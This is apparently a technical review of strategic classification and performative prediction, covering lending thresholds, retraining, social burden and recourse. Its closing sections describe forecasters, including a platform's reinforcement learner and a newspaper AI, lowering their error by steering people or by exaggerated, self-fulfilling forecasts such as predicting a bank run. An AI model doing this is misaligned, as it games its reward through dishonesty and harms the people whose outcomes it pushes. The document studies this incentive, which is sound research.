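Avasarala and colleagues attribute the gap to the theorem's use of a worst-case estimate of how sharply the loss can change. The theorem correctly identifies low costs, strong responses and changes that spread through many features as what makes retraining unstable. But a lender can't use it to predict whether its own model will settle. At a κ of 5, the theorem gives no guarantee for either data set, yet full retraining succeeded on one and failed on the other. The lender would have to run a simulation, using a causal graph that it assumes is correct.

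## Whether accuracy is measured before or after people respond

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and improvement conflict partly because they measure accuracy at different times. Hossain and colleagues and Xie and Zhang measure it for people as they were when the data were gathered, while Góis and colleagues and Shavit and colleagues measure it after people have responded to the rule. The two measures can give opposite results. The strict income rule of Góis and colleagues was wrong about one applicant in eight before anyone responded and about nobody afterwards.

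A lender should usually care about the error after response, because its profit or loss depends on what borrowers are like when they take out the loan. Other decision-makers may need a different measure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that give extra care to patients they expect to readmit soon. As with Wisconsin's high-risk labels, the forecast turns out wrong if the help works, so the hospital can't use the error after response to judge how good the forecast was.

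### One lender at two thresholds

The lender in the first section accepted applicants with a creditworthiness x (their chance of repaying) of at least 0.5, and applicants would raise x by up to 0.2 to get a loan. Suppose the lender raises the threshold to 0.7. The applicants who raise x are then those who start between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Applicants, by original x | Before response | After, if movers game | After, if movers improve |
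|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 (rejected) | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 (the movers) | 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.120 | 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 |
| 0.7 and above (accepted) | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| **Total with a threshold of 0.7** | **0.290** | **0.250** | **0.230** |
| **Total with a threshold of 0.5** | **0.250** | **0.290** | **0.270** |

A developer who compared the two thresholds on past records would choose 0.5. Once applicants respond, whether by gaming or improving, the lender makes four more errors per hundred applicants with that threshold than with the other.

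If applicants game, the higher threshold brings the error back to exactly 0.25, because the lender accepts the same people as it did before anyone responded. The only difference is that applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 must now spend effort to get a loan they used to get without any. Ahmadi and colleagues describe this correction, and Shrivastava and colleagues prove that it works for any linear rule in their model.

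The same correction also reduces error when people improve, for two reasons. Applicants just below the old threshold used to move up to it, where the lender was wrong about half of them. The lender now rejects these applicants and is wrong only about the minority who would have repaid. Applicants just above the old threshold, who used to stay where they were, now become safer borrowers. In the lender's case, each change lowers the error by 0.02, so it falls from 0.27 to 0.23.

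For this lender, the best threshold under improvement is the one that guards against gaming, which is the upper of the two limits Shrivastava and colleagues give. In other cases, the best threshold can lie strictly between the limits. If the chance of repaying almost stopped rising at 0.6, the best threshold would be 0.6, since a higher one would turn more people away without making the movers much safer.

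The lower limit holds in general, but the upper one does not. Suppose the chance of repaying passes 50% at 0.5, rises slowly to 55% at 0.7, and then rises steeply to 95% at 0.72. The threshold that guards against gaming is still 0.7. If it is raised to 0.72, however, the fifth of applicants who respond repay 95% of the time instead of 55%, and the overall error falls by about 7 percentage points. For evenly spread applicants, the upper limit holds if each equal step above the ordinary threshold raises the chance of repaying by no more than the step before.

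Their experiments, which simulate both people's responses and the new outcomes, mostly favour planning for improvement. On home equity loan data, the error after people responded was 22.0% for their method, 32.5% for a classifier built to guard only against gaming and 38.9% for an ordinary classifier. The law school data go against the advice to guard against gaming when in doubt, because the ordinary classifier had an error of 5.3% and the one built to guard against gaming had 30.1%. The researchers gave extra weight to the rarer outcome when they trained these two classifiers, so the comparison may not be a fair test of the theorem.

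Guarding against gaming can also discourage people who would have improved. On the census income data, 725 simulated people went from a bad outcome to a good one under the classifier designed to anticipate only gaming, compared with 2,310 under the method designed to account for improvement.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues give a general definition of error after response that covers any kind of reaction. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that exist once the decision-maker has deployed it, and ℓ for the loss on one person. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

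PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model only needs the lowest loss on the data it has induced. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a lender that sets interest rates.

Suppose half of the borrowers have a steady job. The lender forecasts that those with a steady job will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and that the others will repay with probability 0.5 − θ. If everyone paid the same interest rate, the two groups' repayment rates would be 0.7 and 0.3. But the lender charges lower interest to people with higher forecasts, which makes repayment easier, so the actual rates become 0.7 + 0.25θ and 0.3 − 0.25θ. The table gives the mean squared error of three models.

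| Model | θ | Forecast for steady jobs | Share who then repay | Error before response | Error after response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on past records | 0.200 | 70% | 75% | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 77% | 77% | 0.214 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 90% | 80% | 0.250 | 0.170 |

Measuring accuracy after people respond, rather than before, reverses the models' ranking. The stable model's forecasts come true, so the lender would have no reason to change it after seeing new data. The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated, and retraining would make them less extreme. It still has the lowest error because its interest rates make repayment and default easier to predict, partly by pushing more people without steady jobs into default.

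Retraining leads to the stable model in this case. If the lender starts with a θ of 0.2 and refits after each round, θ goes to 0.25, then 0.2625, and so on towards 0.267. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, where the shift is measured by the *earth mover's distance*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which limits how far the best model can move when the data shift. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before, so the changes shrink toward zero if this factor is below 1. In the lending example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so each change is a quarter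 of the last.

Retraining can go on forever if the condition fails. For example, an app might forecast the chance of a jam on a road. If the forecast is 50% or more, every driver avoids the road and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, every driver takes the road and it jams. An app that retrains on the latest result will switch between forecasts of 0 and 1 and be wrong each time. No stable model exists, and a forecast of exactly 50% has the lowest squared error.

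When retraining settles, the result may be close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data, so the two are close if people respond weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, and that this risk can exceed the best model's by an arbitrarily large amount.

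A change to the lending example shows how this happens. Suppose that people with and without steady jobs would be equally likely to repay at the same interest rate, but that interest rates strongly affect repayment, with an ε of 0.8. If a lender starts by forecasting 100% repayment for people with steady jobs and 0% for people without, 90% and 10% repay, and its error is 0.10. It refits and forecasts 90% and 10%. The interest rates are now closer together, so 82% and 18% repay, and the error rises to 0.154. The next round raises it to 0.189. Although each refit is the right response to the latest data, retraining ends with a forecast of 50% for everyone and an error of 0.25, the worst of any model the lender could have used.

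Decision-makers may still aim for a stable model because it is easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that one can check whether a model is stable using only the data it has induced. To confirm that a model is optimal, one would have to know how each other model would perform on the data it would itself induce.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

Retraining can also fail to reach the best model when people respond only by gaming it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study data that become less informative the more heavily a decision depends on them. They find that a decision-maker can make more accurate decisions by committing in advance to give such data less weight than their predictive value seems to justify.

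The university from the earlier example can illustrate this if its only aim is now to forecast talent, which has a variance of 1, from an aptitude test. Without coaching, the score equals talent. The university gives the score a weight of b, and half of the applicants respond by getting enough coaching to raise their score by b. If the university refits its intercept, the error after response is

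(1 − b)² + b⁴/4.

The first part of the error comes from giving too little weight to real talent, and the second from not knowing who had coaching. With a weight of 1, which is best on past records, the error is 0.25. Retraining settles at a weight of 0.85 and an error of 0.152. The lowest possible error is 0.141, at a weight of 0.77.

The university will find it hard to keep to a weight of 0.77. Once applicants have responded to that weight, their scores contain less coaching, and the best weight for those scores is 0.87. Switching to 0.87 would cut the error to 0.129. But if applicants learn to expect the switch, they will get more coaching, and further refitting will lead the university back to the stable model. The university therefore needs a way to commit to 0.77, such as publishing a formula that it can't revise after the scores come in.

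As in the earlier example, accuracy falls because applicants differ in how much they game. Björkegren and colleagues point out that these differences can even improve forecasts if the people with the best outcomes find gaming easiest, because gaming then helps to identify them.

### Evidence from phones in Kenya

The method that Björkegren and colleagues tested in Kenya assumes that publishing the weights β moves a person's behaviour from x to x + C⁻¹β, where the matrix C records how hard each behaviour is to fake. The researchers then choose the weights that minimise

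Σ (y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β))².

Ordinary regression leaves out the term with C. The researchers call their rule "stable", but in Perdomo and colleagues' terms it is "optimal", because it minimises the error after people respond. The current version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), is titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, which avoids the confusion.

They first ran a simulation with numbers chosen to show how badly standard methods can do. In it, one behaviour is by far the most useful for prediction and also the easiest to fake, and some people are ten times better at faking than others.

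| Rule | Squared error without gaming | Squared error with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Planned for gaming from the start | 9.2 | 1.94 |

On past records, the rule that plans for gaming has more than thirty times the error of ordinary regression, but once people game the rules, its error is about two thousand times smaller. Retraining nearly matches it, but only after the decision-maker has published a thousand rules and used the data from all of them. Retraining on only the latest data alternated between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easy to game and never settled. The rule that plans for gaming also needs good estimates of how hard gaming is. When the researchers doubled the estimated difficulty and ignored the links between behaviours,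 the rule's error rose to 10.8, though two rounds of retraining brought it down to 2.5.

For the field experiment, they recruited smartphone owners in Nairobi and asked them to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making actual loans, so they paid people for being classified in a certain way. The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks nobody had a reason to change, so the app recorded ordinary behaviour. A survey supplied the facts to predict, such as income.
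2. In other weeks the app offered randomly chosen rewards for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. Some participants faced an ordinary rule and others one that planned for gaming, and the researchers varied how much they revealed about the rule.

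People responded most when the behavior was easy to change. Each cent offered per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while the same reward for calling different people during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th, and differences like this make gaming harmful to forecasts.

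As the first section noted, revealing the rule reduced predictive performance by 23%, but by only about 8% when the rule was designed with gaming in mind, so a lender that has to explain its decisions can avoid much of the loss. But the predictions were weak even before anyone had a reason to game the rules. Rules based on three behaviours explained under 2% of the variation in income and under 1% in intelligence scores, though they explained 62% of the variation in overall phone activity. The researchers had also discussed with participants how to change each behaviour, to imitate what people might learn on their own over time. The percentages may be quite different for a real credit score, where borrowers have more at stake and may have to discover the rule for themselves.

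### Learning from people who have changed

A decision-maker who measures a model's error after one group of people has responded to its predictions still has to judge how accurate the model will be for others. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a public employment service that tests a model in a few job centres before using it nationwide. The model predicts who will stay unemployed, and those at high risk get training. If the training works, the test records describe people whose employment outcomes the model has already changed.

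The model's error could be higher in the whole population than in the test records, but only up to a proven limit. The limit has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that grows with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose records changed. The second part also grows with each round of retraining, exponentially if the model and the data react strongly to each other. A service that helps more people changes more records, so it gets a weaker guarantee about its forecasts for everyone else.

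To see how large the limit might be, they used German labour market records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. At least one feature changed within 14 days for 1,816 of them (3%). With 95% confidence, the error of a model retrained on the changed records would exceed its training error by no more than 0.30 in log loss. For comparison, a forecast of 50% for everyone has a log loss of 0.69. Of the 0.30, 0.01 comes from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the 3% whose features changed.

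These figures illustrate the theorem and don't measure the effect of any real forecast. The records don't show what forecasts people received, so the changes could have had other causes. In another calculation, the researchers simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people and assumed that it always led to a job. The limit rose as more people received training.

The limit is also a worst case, in which people in the test behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so a real model could do much better. Shavit and colleagues and Harris and colleagues can learn from people's responses because they assume that effects are linear and that people respond in a known way. Rodemann and colleagues assume far less about how people respond, so each changed record makes the rest of the population harder to predict. They advise keeping the model fitted to the original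 records, for which their guarantee is strongest, and using the later rounds to estimate how many people will respond.

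## Who gains and who pays when the model is adjusted

When the lender raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it makes fewer mistakes whether applicants game the rule or improve, but applicants must do more to qualify. The table shows how each threshold affects applicants. As before, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each rise of 0.1 in creditworthiness takes 0.5 of effort. The net benefit is the value of the loans minus the effort, averaged over all applicants.

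| Threshold | Accepted | Who has to make an effort | Net benefit | Average rise in chance of repaying, if movers improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, before anyone responds | 50% | Nobody | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, after response | 70% | Those from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.7, after response | 50% | Those from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

At either threshold, a fifth of applicants respond and move up by 0.1 on average, so the stricter rule changes who improves but not the total improvement. Applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 no longer find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, and those between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to improve to get loans. For every 1,000 applicants, each group loses 100 units of net benefit, while the lender's profit rises by only 40 if it earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default.

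The price depends on how much people want the loan. In the linear model of Shrivastava and colleagues, a decision-maker that wants its old decisions back has to raise the threshold by

β × (the largest wⱼ/αⱼ),

where β is what acceptance is worth to a person, wⱼ is the rule's weight on feature j, and αⱼ is the cost of raising that feature by one unit. For the lender this is 1 × 1/5 = 0.2. If a loan were worth 2 to applicants, they would be willing to move by 0.4, and the lender would need a threshold of 0.9. Whatever the loan is worth, an applicant who only just qualified under the old rule has to spend its entire value to qualify under the new one.

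### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of this price. The *social burden* of a rule f is the average cost that people with good outcomes would have to pay to get accepted:

B(f) = E[lowest cost c(x, x′) of reaching an x′ that f accepts | y = 1].

People whom the rule already accepts add zero to the social burden. Those who would give up because the burden is too great still count in full. The lender's rule has a social burden of 0.21 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.57 at a threshold of 0.7.

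Milli and colleagues assume that people's responses to a rule never change their outcomes, that moving to features associated with a better chance of a good outcome always takes effort, and that larger moves take more. They prove that any rule more accurate than the ordinary one once people respond also has a higher social burden. Under these assumptions, every rule works like a threshold on the chance of a good outcome. Lowering the threshold below the ordinary rule's one half only accepts more people who will probably fail, so a decision-maker can gain accuracy only by raising it. A higher threshold increases the social burden because it takes more effort to reach for everyone below it, including those who would have succeeded.

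The lender can set a threshold below the most accurate one. If applicants game the rule, a threshold of 0.6 achieves three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy and imposes about two fifths of the extra burden. It is also the lowest threshold that the lender would have no reason to change after seeing how people responded. Applicants who game their way up to 0.6 repay half the time on average, so the lender would gain nothing by turning them away.

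Milli and colleagues think many decision-makers should choose such a middle point. They give the example of an aid organisation that uses a model to find people in need after a natural disaster. If it ignores gaming, it wastes scarce supplies on people who don't need them. If it guards against gaming as strictly as possible, people who have just lost their homes may find it very hard to prove they qualify.

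### Who bears most of it

The burden falls most heavily on groups whose qualified members look less qualified to the model. Milli and colleagues give the example of job applications in which grammatical errors count against the applicant. Careless applicants make such errors, but so do careful applicants who are not native speakers. Careful non-native speakers therefore start further from the threshold. Under mild conditions on how hard it is to change the features the model uses, Milli and colleagues prove that the gap in burden between the groups grows as the threshold rises.

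They found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The researchers had no data on how hard it is to raise a score, so they assumed that every point is equally hard to gain and tried several levels of difficulty. At every level, a higher threshold widened the difference in burden.

A group can also bear more of the burden because change is harder for its members. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same creditworthiness as the first, but each improvement takes twice the effort. Its social burden is then twice as high at any threshold, so the difference between the groups grows from 0.21 to 0.57 when the lender raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Before anyone responded, the lender would have accepted half of each group at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, after applicants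 respond, it accepts the same half of the first group but only 40% of the second, whose members are willing to raise their scores by only 0.1.

A concession meant to help everyone equally can have the same effect. Milli and colleagues cite evidence from universities that gave new parents of either sex an extra year before their tenure review. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done in the extra year.

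*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) adds that a fixed threshold inevitably treats some very similar people differently. With a threshold of 0.7, an applicant at 0.51 can get a loan and one at 0.49 can't. But the applicant at 0.51 gains little, because qualifying takes 0.95 of effort for a loan worth 1.

### When the lender plans for its own advice

Fokkema and colleagues study what happens when a lender that has to offer recourse predicts how people will respond to its advice and adjusts its model in advance. They assume that for every rule the lender could use, there is a stricter one that makes the same decisions after people follow the advice as the original would have made before. This holds, for instance, if the rules are linear and people follow advice only when it asks them to move less than a certain distance, because the lender can then shift its threshold by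 that distance.

If the advice never changes anyone's outcome, the lowest error the lender can reach is the same with or without recourse. The lender accepts the same people it would have accepted without recourse, but it has to run a recourse system and some of its customers have to follow the advice. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse has only negative effects in this case.

If people do improve, the stricter rule lowers the error by Δ. The decisions are the same as without recourse, so the whole reduction comes from changed outcomes. Everyone who moves gets accepted, so each additional person who repays means one fewer mistake, and Δ equals the average improvement, which is 0.02 for the lender.

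Fokkema and colleagues say this is the only case where they find an advantage to recourse, and suggest that future work could also count people's effort. In the lending example, applicants spend an average of 0.1 units of effort and the error falls by 0.02, so the advantage disappears if a unit of effort counts for more than a fifth of a unit of error.

Recourse is meant to help applicants the lender would otherwise reject. But with a threshold of 0.7, the advice is worth following only for applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, whom the lender would have accepted if it didn't have to give advice. Applicants below 0.5 also receive advice, but the loan isn't worth what they would have to do to follow it.

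*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) argues that a profit-seeking decision-maker, such as a lender, may prefer to give no advice on recourse. When fewer people receive this advice, the average burden of getting accepted rises and more people turn to manipulation, often harming disadvantaged groups most. The paper finds that a third party, such as a government, can counter this by subsidizing recourse.

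### When both sides can gain

So far, a loan has always been good for the borrower. Góis and colleagues point out that someone who gets a mortgage and later defaults may lose the house, and that a student admitted to a course that is too hard may fail it. They therefore subtract a long-term harm δ₂ whenever the decision-maker accepts someone whose outcome turns out to be bad. A person's total benefit is

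δ × (accepted) − effort − δ₂ × (accepted, but with a bad outcome),

where δ is the immediate value of acceptance.

If δ₂ is zero, they prove that people lose on average when the decision-maker starts to anticipate their responses, even if changing their features improves their outcomes. The decision-maker accepts fewer people, and some of those it still accepts have to do more. If δ₂ is large enough, people can gain as well. The condition is

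δ₂ > (C + δ(L + D)) / (S + D),

where

- C is the increase in average effort;
- L is the share of people who would have succeeded but no longer get accepted;
- D is the share who would have failed and no longer get accepted;
- S is the share who get accepted either way but now succeed instead of failing.

The fraction divides what people lose through extra effort and lost acceptances by the share who avoid a bad outcome after being accepted. Both sides gain if the harm avoided is worth more than the extra effort and lost acceptances.

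When the lender moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and improvement is real, C is 0 because total effort stays the same. L and D are both 0.1, since half of the applicants who no longer get a loan would have repaid it. S is 0.02. Applicants as a group therefore gain if the harm to them from a default is more than 0.2/0.12, or about 1.67, times the benefit of a loan. Góis and colleagues also give an example in which the harm can be smaller than the immediate value of acceptance.

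But an average gain can hide large differences between applicants. Those between 0.3 and 0.5 are better off without the loan once δ₂ is above 1, because half of them would have defaulted. Those between 0.5 and 0.7 spend an average of 0.5 on effort to reduce their chance of default by 0.1, so they gain on average only if δ₂ is above 5. When δ₂ is between 1.67 and 5, the stricter threshold therefore protects the weaker applicants but harms the stronger ones. If applicants only game the rule, the group as a whole still gains once δ₂ is above 1.67, but those between 0.5 and 0.7 never gain, however harmful a default is.

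The condition also assumes that people ignore the harm when they decide how to respond. With a δ₂ of 1.67, an applicant who works up to a threshold of 0.5 faces an expected harm of 0.83, which leaves only 0.17 of the loan's value to cover the effort. An applicant who took this harm into account would hardly respond at all. Much of the benefit of strictness in this example comes from refusing loans that people would not have sought if they had considered the risk of default.

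Góis and colleagues tested this in simulations with δ set at 0.3. They varied δ₂ and ε, which measures how much the decision-maker dislikes rejecting people, even correctly. A bank has this preference because it earns nothing from borrowers it turns away. With ε at zero, people gained from the decision-maker's foresight only when δ₂ was above a threshold, as the condition implies.

When ε is higher, a decision-maker that ignores how people respond avoids rejections by accepting more people who will fail. One that anticipates their responses can instead get people to improve until they qualify. People who suffer a lot from a bad outcome prefer the second approach, while those who suffer little care mainly about how many people are accepted.

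### Weighing three interests

Xie and Zhang build such interests into training. Their method chooses the model f that minimises

ℓ_DW + λ₁ ℓ_SWF + λ₂ ℓ_AW.

The prediction loss represents the decision-maker's interests, the penalties for small improvements and for harm represent society's, and the penalty for underestimating people represents the interests of those the model scores. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two interests count.

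Xie and Zhang penalize underestimation rather than social burden because effort that really improves someone's outcome isn't necessarily a burden. But this means their objective gives no weight to effort. A model can also avoid all underestimation by giving everyone the highest score, so a large λ₂ pushes it towards leniency.

They compared their method with the lookahead method of Rosenfeld and colleagues, among others. They simulated people's responses, and on the real data they generated the outcomes with a neural network fitted to the records. In the table, social welfare combines average improvement with any harm to individuals, and lower underestimation is better.

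| Data | Method | Accuracy before response | Social welfare | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Lookahead | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| | Xie and Zhang | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| German credit | Lookahead | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| | Xie and Zhang | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| California incomes | Lookahead | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | Xie and Zhang | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

All three interests benefited only on the artificial data. On the German data, the method halved underestimation but lowered accuracy by four points, which is less than accuracy varied between runs. On the California data, social welfare more than tripled, but the model underestimated people more. Xie and Zhang chose the weights that gave the highest sum of the three measures, and they note that this can sacrifice one party. A developer who cared most about applicants would choose different weights, but raising λ₂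 reduced accuracy on all three data sets, and sharply on the artificial one.

### Equal accuracy at different prices

The theorem of Milli and colleagues compares thresholds on people's true chance of success. Developers don't know that chance and must choose among imperfect models, so they may be able to reduce the social burden without losing accuracy. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) plots accuracy against social burden for many models trained on real data. Models with similar accuracy often had very different burdens. On average, the burden was highest at middling accuracy. It was consistently lower for the most accurate models, and varied less among them.

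Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, search for models with a low burden. They argue that the usual test of fair recourse, which compares the average cost per rejected person, misses how many people each group has to send through the process. If a lender rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from another group of the same size, equal costs per person still put ten times the burden on the second group. They therefore calculate each group's social burden as

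(share of qualified people rejected) × (average cost of recourse for those people).

Their method trains a model, calculates the burden of recourse for each qualified person the model rejects, and retrains it with more weight on those with the highest burden. It doesn't require data on anyone's race or sex. On the Adult income data, with one standard way of finding recourse, the burden on the worst-off racial group fell from 4.56 to 3.01, while accuracy rose from 81% to 82%. The difference between the groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85 because the other group's burden fell further. An adjustment meant to equalise the share of qualified people accepted in each group raised the worst-off group's burden to 4.96.

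These gains were possible because the original model was very strict, accepting only 27% of qualified people in the group it served worst. The new model accepted 52%. Overall accuracy could fall when the researchers gave high-cost cases much more weight. They measured accuracy before anyone followed the advice. A more lenient model also makes it easier for unqualified people to get accepted, so the experiment doesn't show that a lender could avoid the trade-off once people respond to the advice.

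A low burden may also depend on whether the decision-maker can detect gaming. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026) model lenders and applicants who copy their most successful peers. Lenders choose a medium or a high threshold. Good applicants can pay to exceed the high threshold, and bad applicants can either fake their features at a low cost or improve at a higher one.

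In the main case, half of the applicants are good, and a bad loan costs a lender more than three times what a good one earns. If medium thresholds can't detect faking, nearly all lenders end up using high ones. Good applicants then have to do extra to be approved, bad ones fake but are rejected, and the lenders make almost no mistakes. If medium thresholds can detect faking, lenders adopt them. Good applicants are then approved without doing anything extra, bad ones improve, and the lenders are just as accurate.

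The harsh outcome also depends on the number of lenders. With 100 lenders that could detect faking, it almost never occurred. With only 10, it occurred about 14% of the time, because a few lenders can all drift to the high threshold by chance, and applicants then adapt to it. The lenders' accuracy hardly changed, so no one could have seen the extra burden on good applicants from accuracy figures alone.

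## When rewarding accuracy rewards steering people

A predictor's accuracy can also rise because its forecasts make people easier to predict, whether or not that is good for them. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital model that estimates patients' chance of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the forecast counts as correct. Nobody here is trying to improve the model's accuracy, but a company that sells forecasts may have a financial reason to make them come true. A training process that rewards accuracy can create the same incentive without anyone intending it.

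### Predict, then modify

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe how an internet platform could exploit this. In their fictitious example, a platform wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much drivers use the platform's app at the wheel. The platform then takes four steps:

1. It takes a model trained on its past records.
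2. It picks a sample of drivers, forecasts how much each will use the app in seven days' time, and can share these forecasts with the insurer straight away.
3. During the week, it pushes each driver towards their forecast by changing the number and type of notifications it sends them.
4. It compares the forecasts with what the drivers did and shows the insurer how small the error was.

The third step can run automatically through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. If the reward is for closing the gap between forecast and behaviour, the program will learn to distract the drivers it has labelled dangerous. The platform then makes those drivers riskier, even though the insurer wants to avoid risky drivers. Shmueli and Tafti point out that a team could set up such a reward by mistake.

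They split the squared error after this kind of pushing into three parts:

error = noise + (effect + bias)² + variance.

The noise is how much similar people differ in their behaviour. The effect is the average change the platform causes. The bias is how people would behave on average if the platform didn't push them, minus the model's average forecast. The variance is how much the forecasts would change if the model had learned from different records.

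Suppose the model forecasts 40 minutes of app use for a group of drivers who would really average 30. The bias is −10, which adds 100 to the squared error. If the platform pushes these drivers' average use up by 10 minutes, it eliminates that part of the error, and any upward push of less than 20 minutes reduces it. Pushing can also reduce the noise by making drivers behave more alike.

A poor model can therefore look good until the insurer uses it on drivers the platform hasn't pushed. An A/B test, which splits users into two groups at random and compares them, would also be unlikely to reveal the scheme. The drivers the platform had pushed would be spread across both groups, so their effect on the comparison would cancel out.

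Shmueli and Tafti argue that platforms have the means and the motive to push users towards the behavior they forecast, but say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. Facebook has run an experiment on whether posts in people's feeds affect their emotions, and it uses reinforcement learning to influence whether users click on notifications. It has also offered advertisers a service that targets people by what they are expected to do. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried that once Facebook makes such a prediction, it has a financial interest in making it true. These examples don't show that any platform has pushed users towards its forecasts.

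### A forecast that changes the odds

An invented example shows how the incentive can arise from the scoring alone. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast p of the chance that a shop will close this year. Suppliers and customers who expect it to close go elsewhere, so the true chance becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The only forecast that comes true is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecaster's squared error is (1 − p)² if the shop closes and p² if it stays open, so the expected error is

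q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

= (0.2 + 0.6p) − 2p(0.2 + 0.6p) + p²

= 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second measures how uncertain the event is.

| Forecast | True chance of closing | Error from a wrong forecast | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
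| 0.25 | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest expected error. Forecasting certain closure adds 0.04 to the expected error because the true chance of closure is only 80%, but lowers it by 0.09 because the forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. Forecasting certain survival gives the same expected error, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the shop's survival to its closure.

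A small change in the numbers breaks the tie. If the true chance is 0.22 + 0.6p, forecasting closure has an error of 0.18 and forecasting survival has an error of 0.22. A forecaster that minimises its error will therefore forecast closure, which raises the chance of closing to 82%, compared with 55% under an honest forecast.

### Why honest scoring rules stop working

Squared error is normally a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This works because forecasters usually can't affect q, so they can lower their expected error only by bringing p closer to q. Once the forecast influences the event, they can also lower it by making the event less uncertain.

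Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. For every strictly proper rule (one where only honesty gets the best score), they prove that in some cases the only forecast that comes true does not get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the forecast with the best score almost never comes true exactly.

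For squared error, one can see why by asking what happens if the forecaster moves slightly away from an honest forecast. The error then changes at a rate of

q′(1 − 2q),

where q′ is how fast the true chance rises with the forecast. This is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the true chance is exactly one half. In all other cases, a small exaggeration in one direction lowers the error. The shop is a special case because its honest forecast is one half. The rate there is zero, but the error is at its peak because the forecast has such a strong influence.

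When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the best-scoring forecast can be less extreme. If a forecast of p makes the true chance 0.36 + 0.4p, the honest forecast is 60%, with an error of 0.24. A forecast of 80% makes the true chance 68% and lowers the error to 0.232, the least possible. The best-scoring forecast therefore overstates the chance by 12 percentage points to reduce the error by only 0.008. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

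Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual chance. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, although the first probably saves the bank and the second probably ruins it. Under the example's formula, the AI gets the lowest expected error by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the chance of one about 95%.

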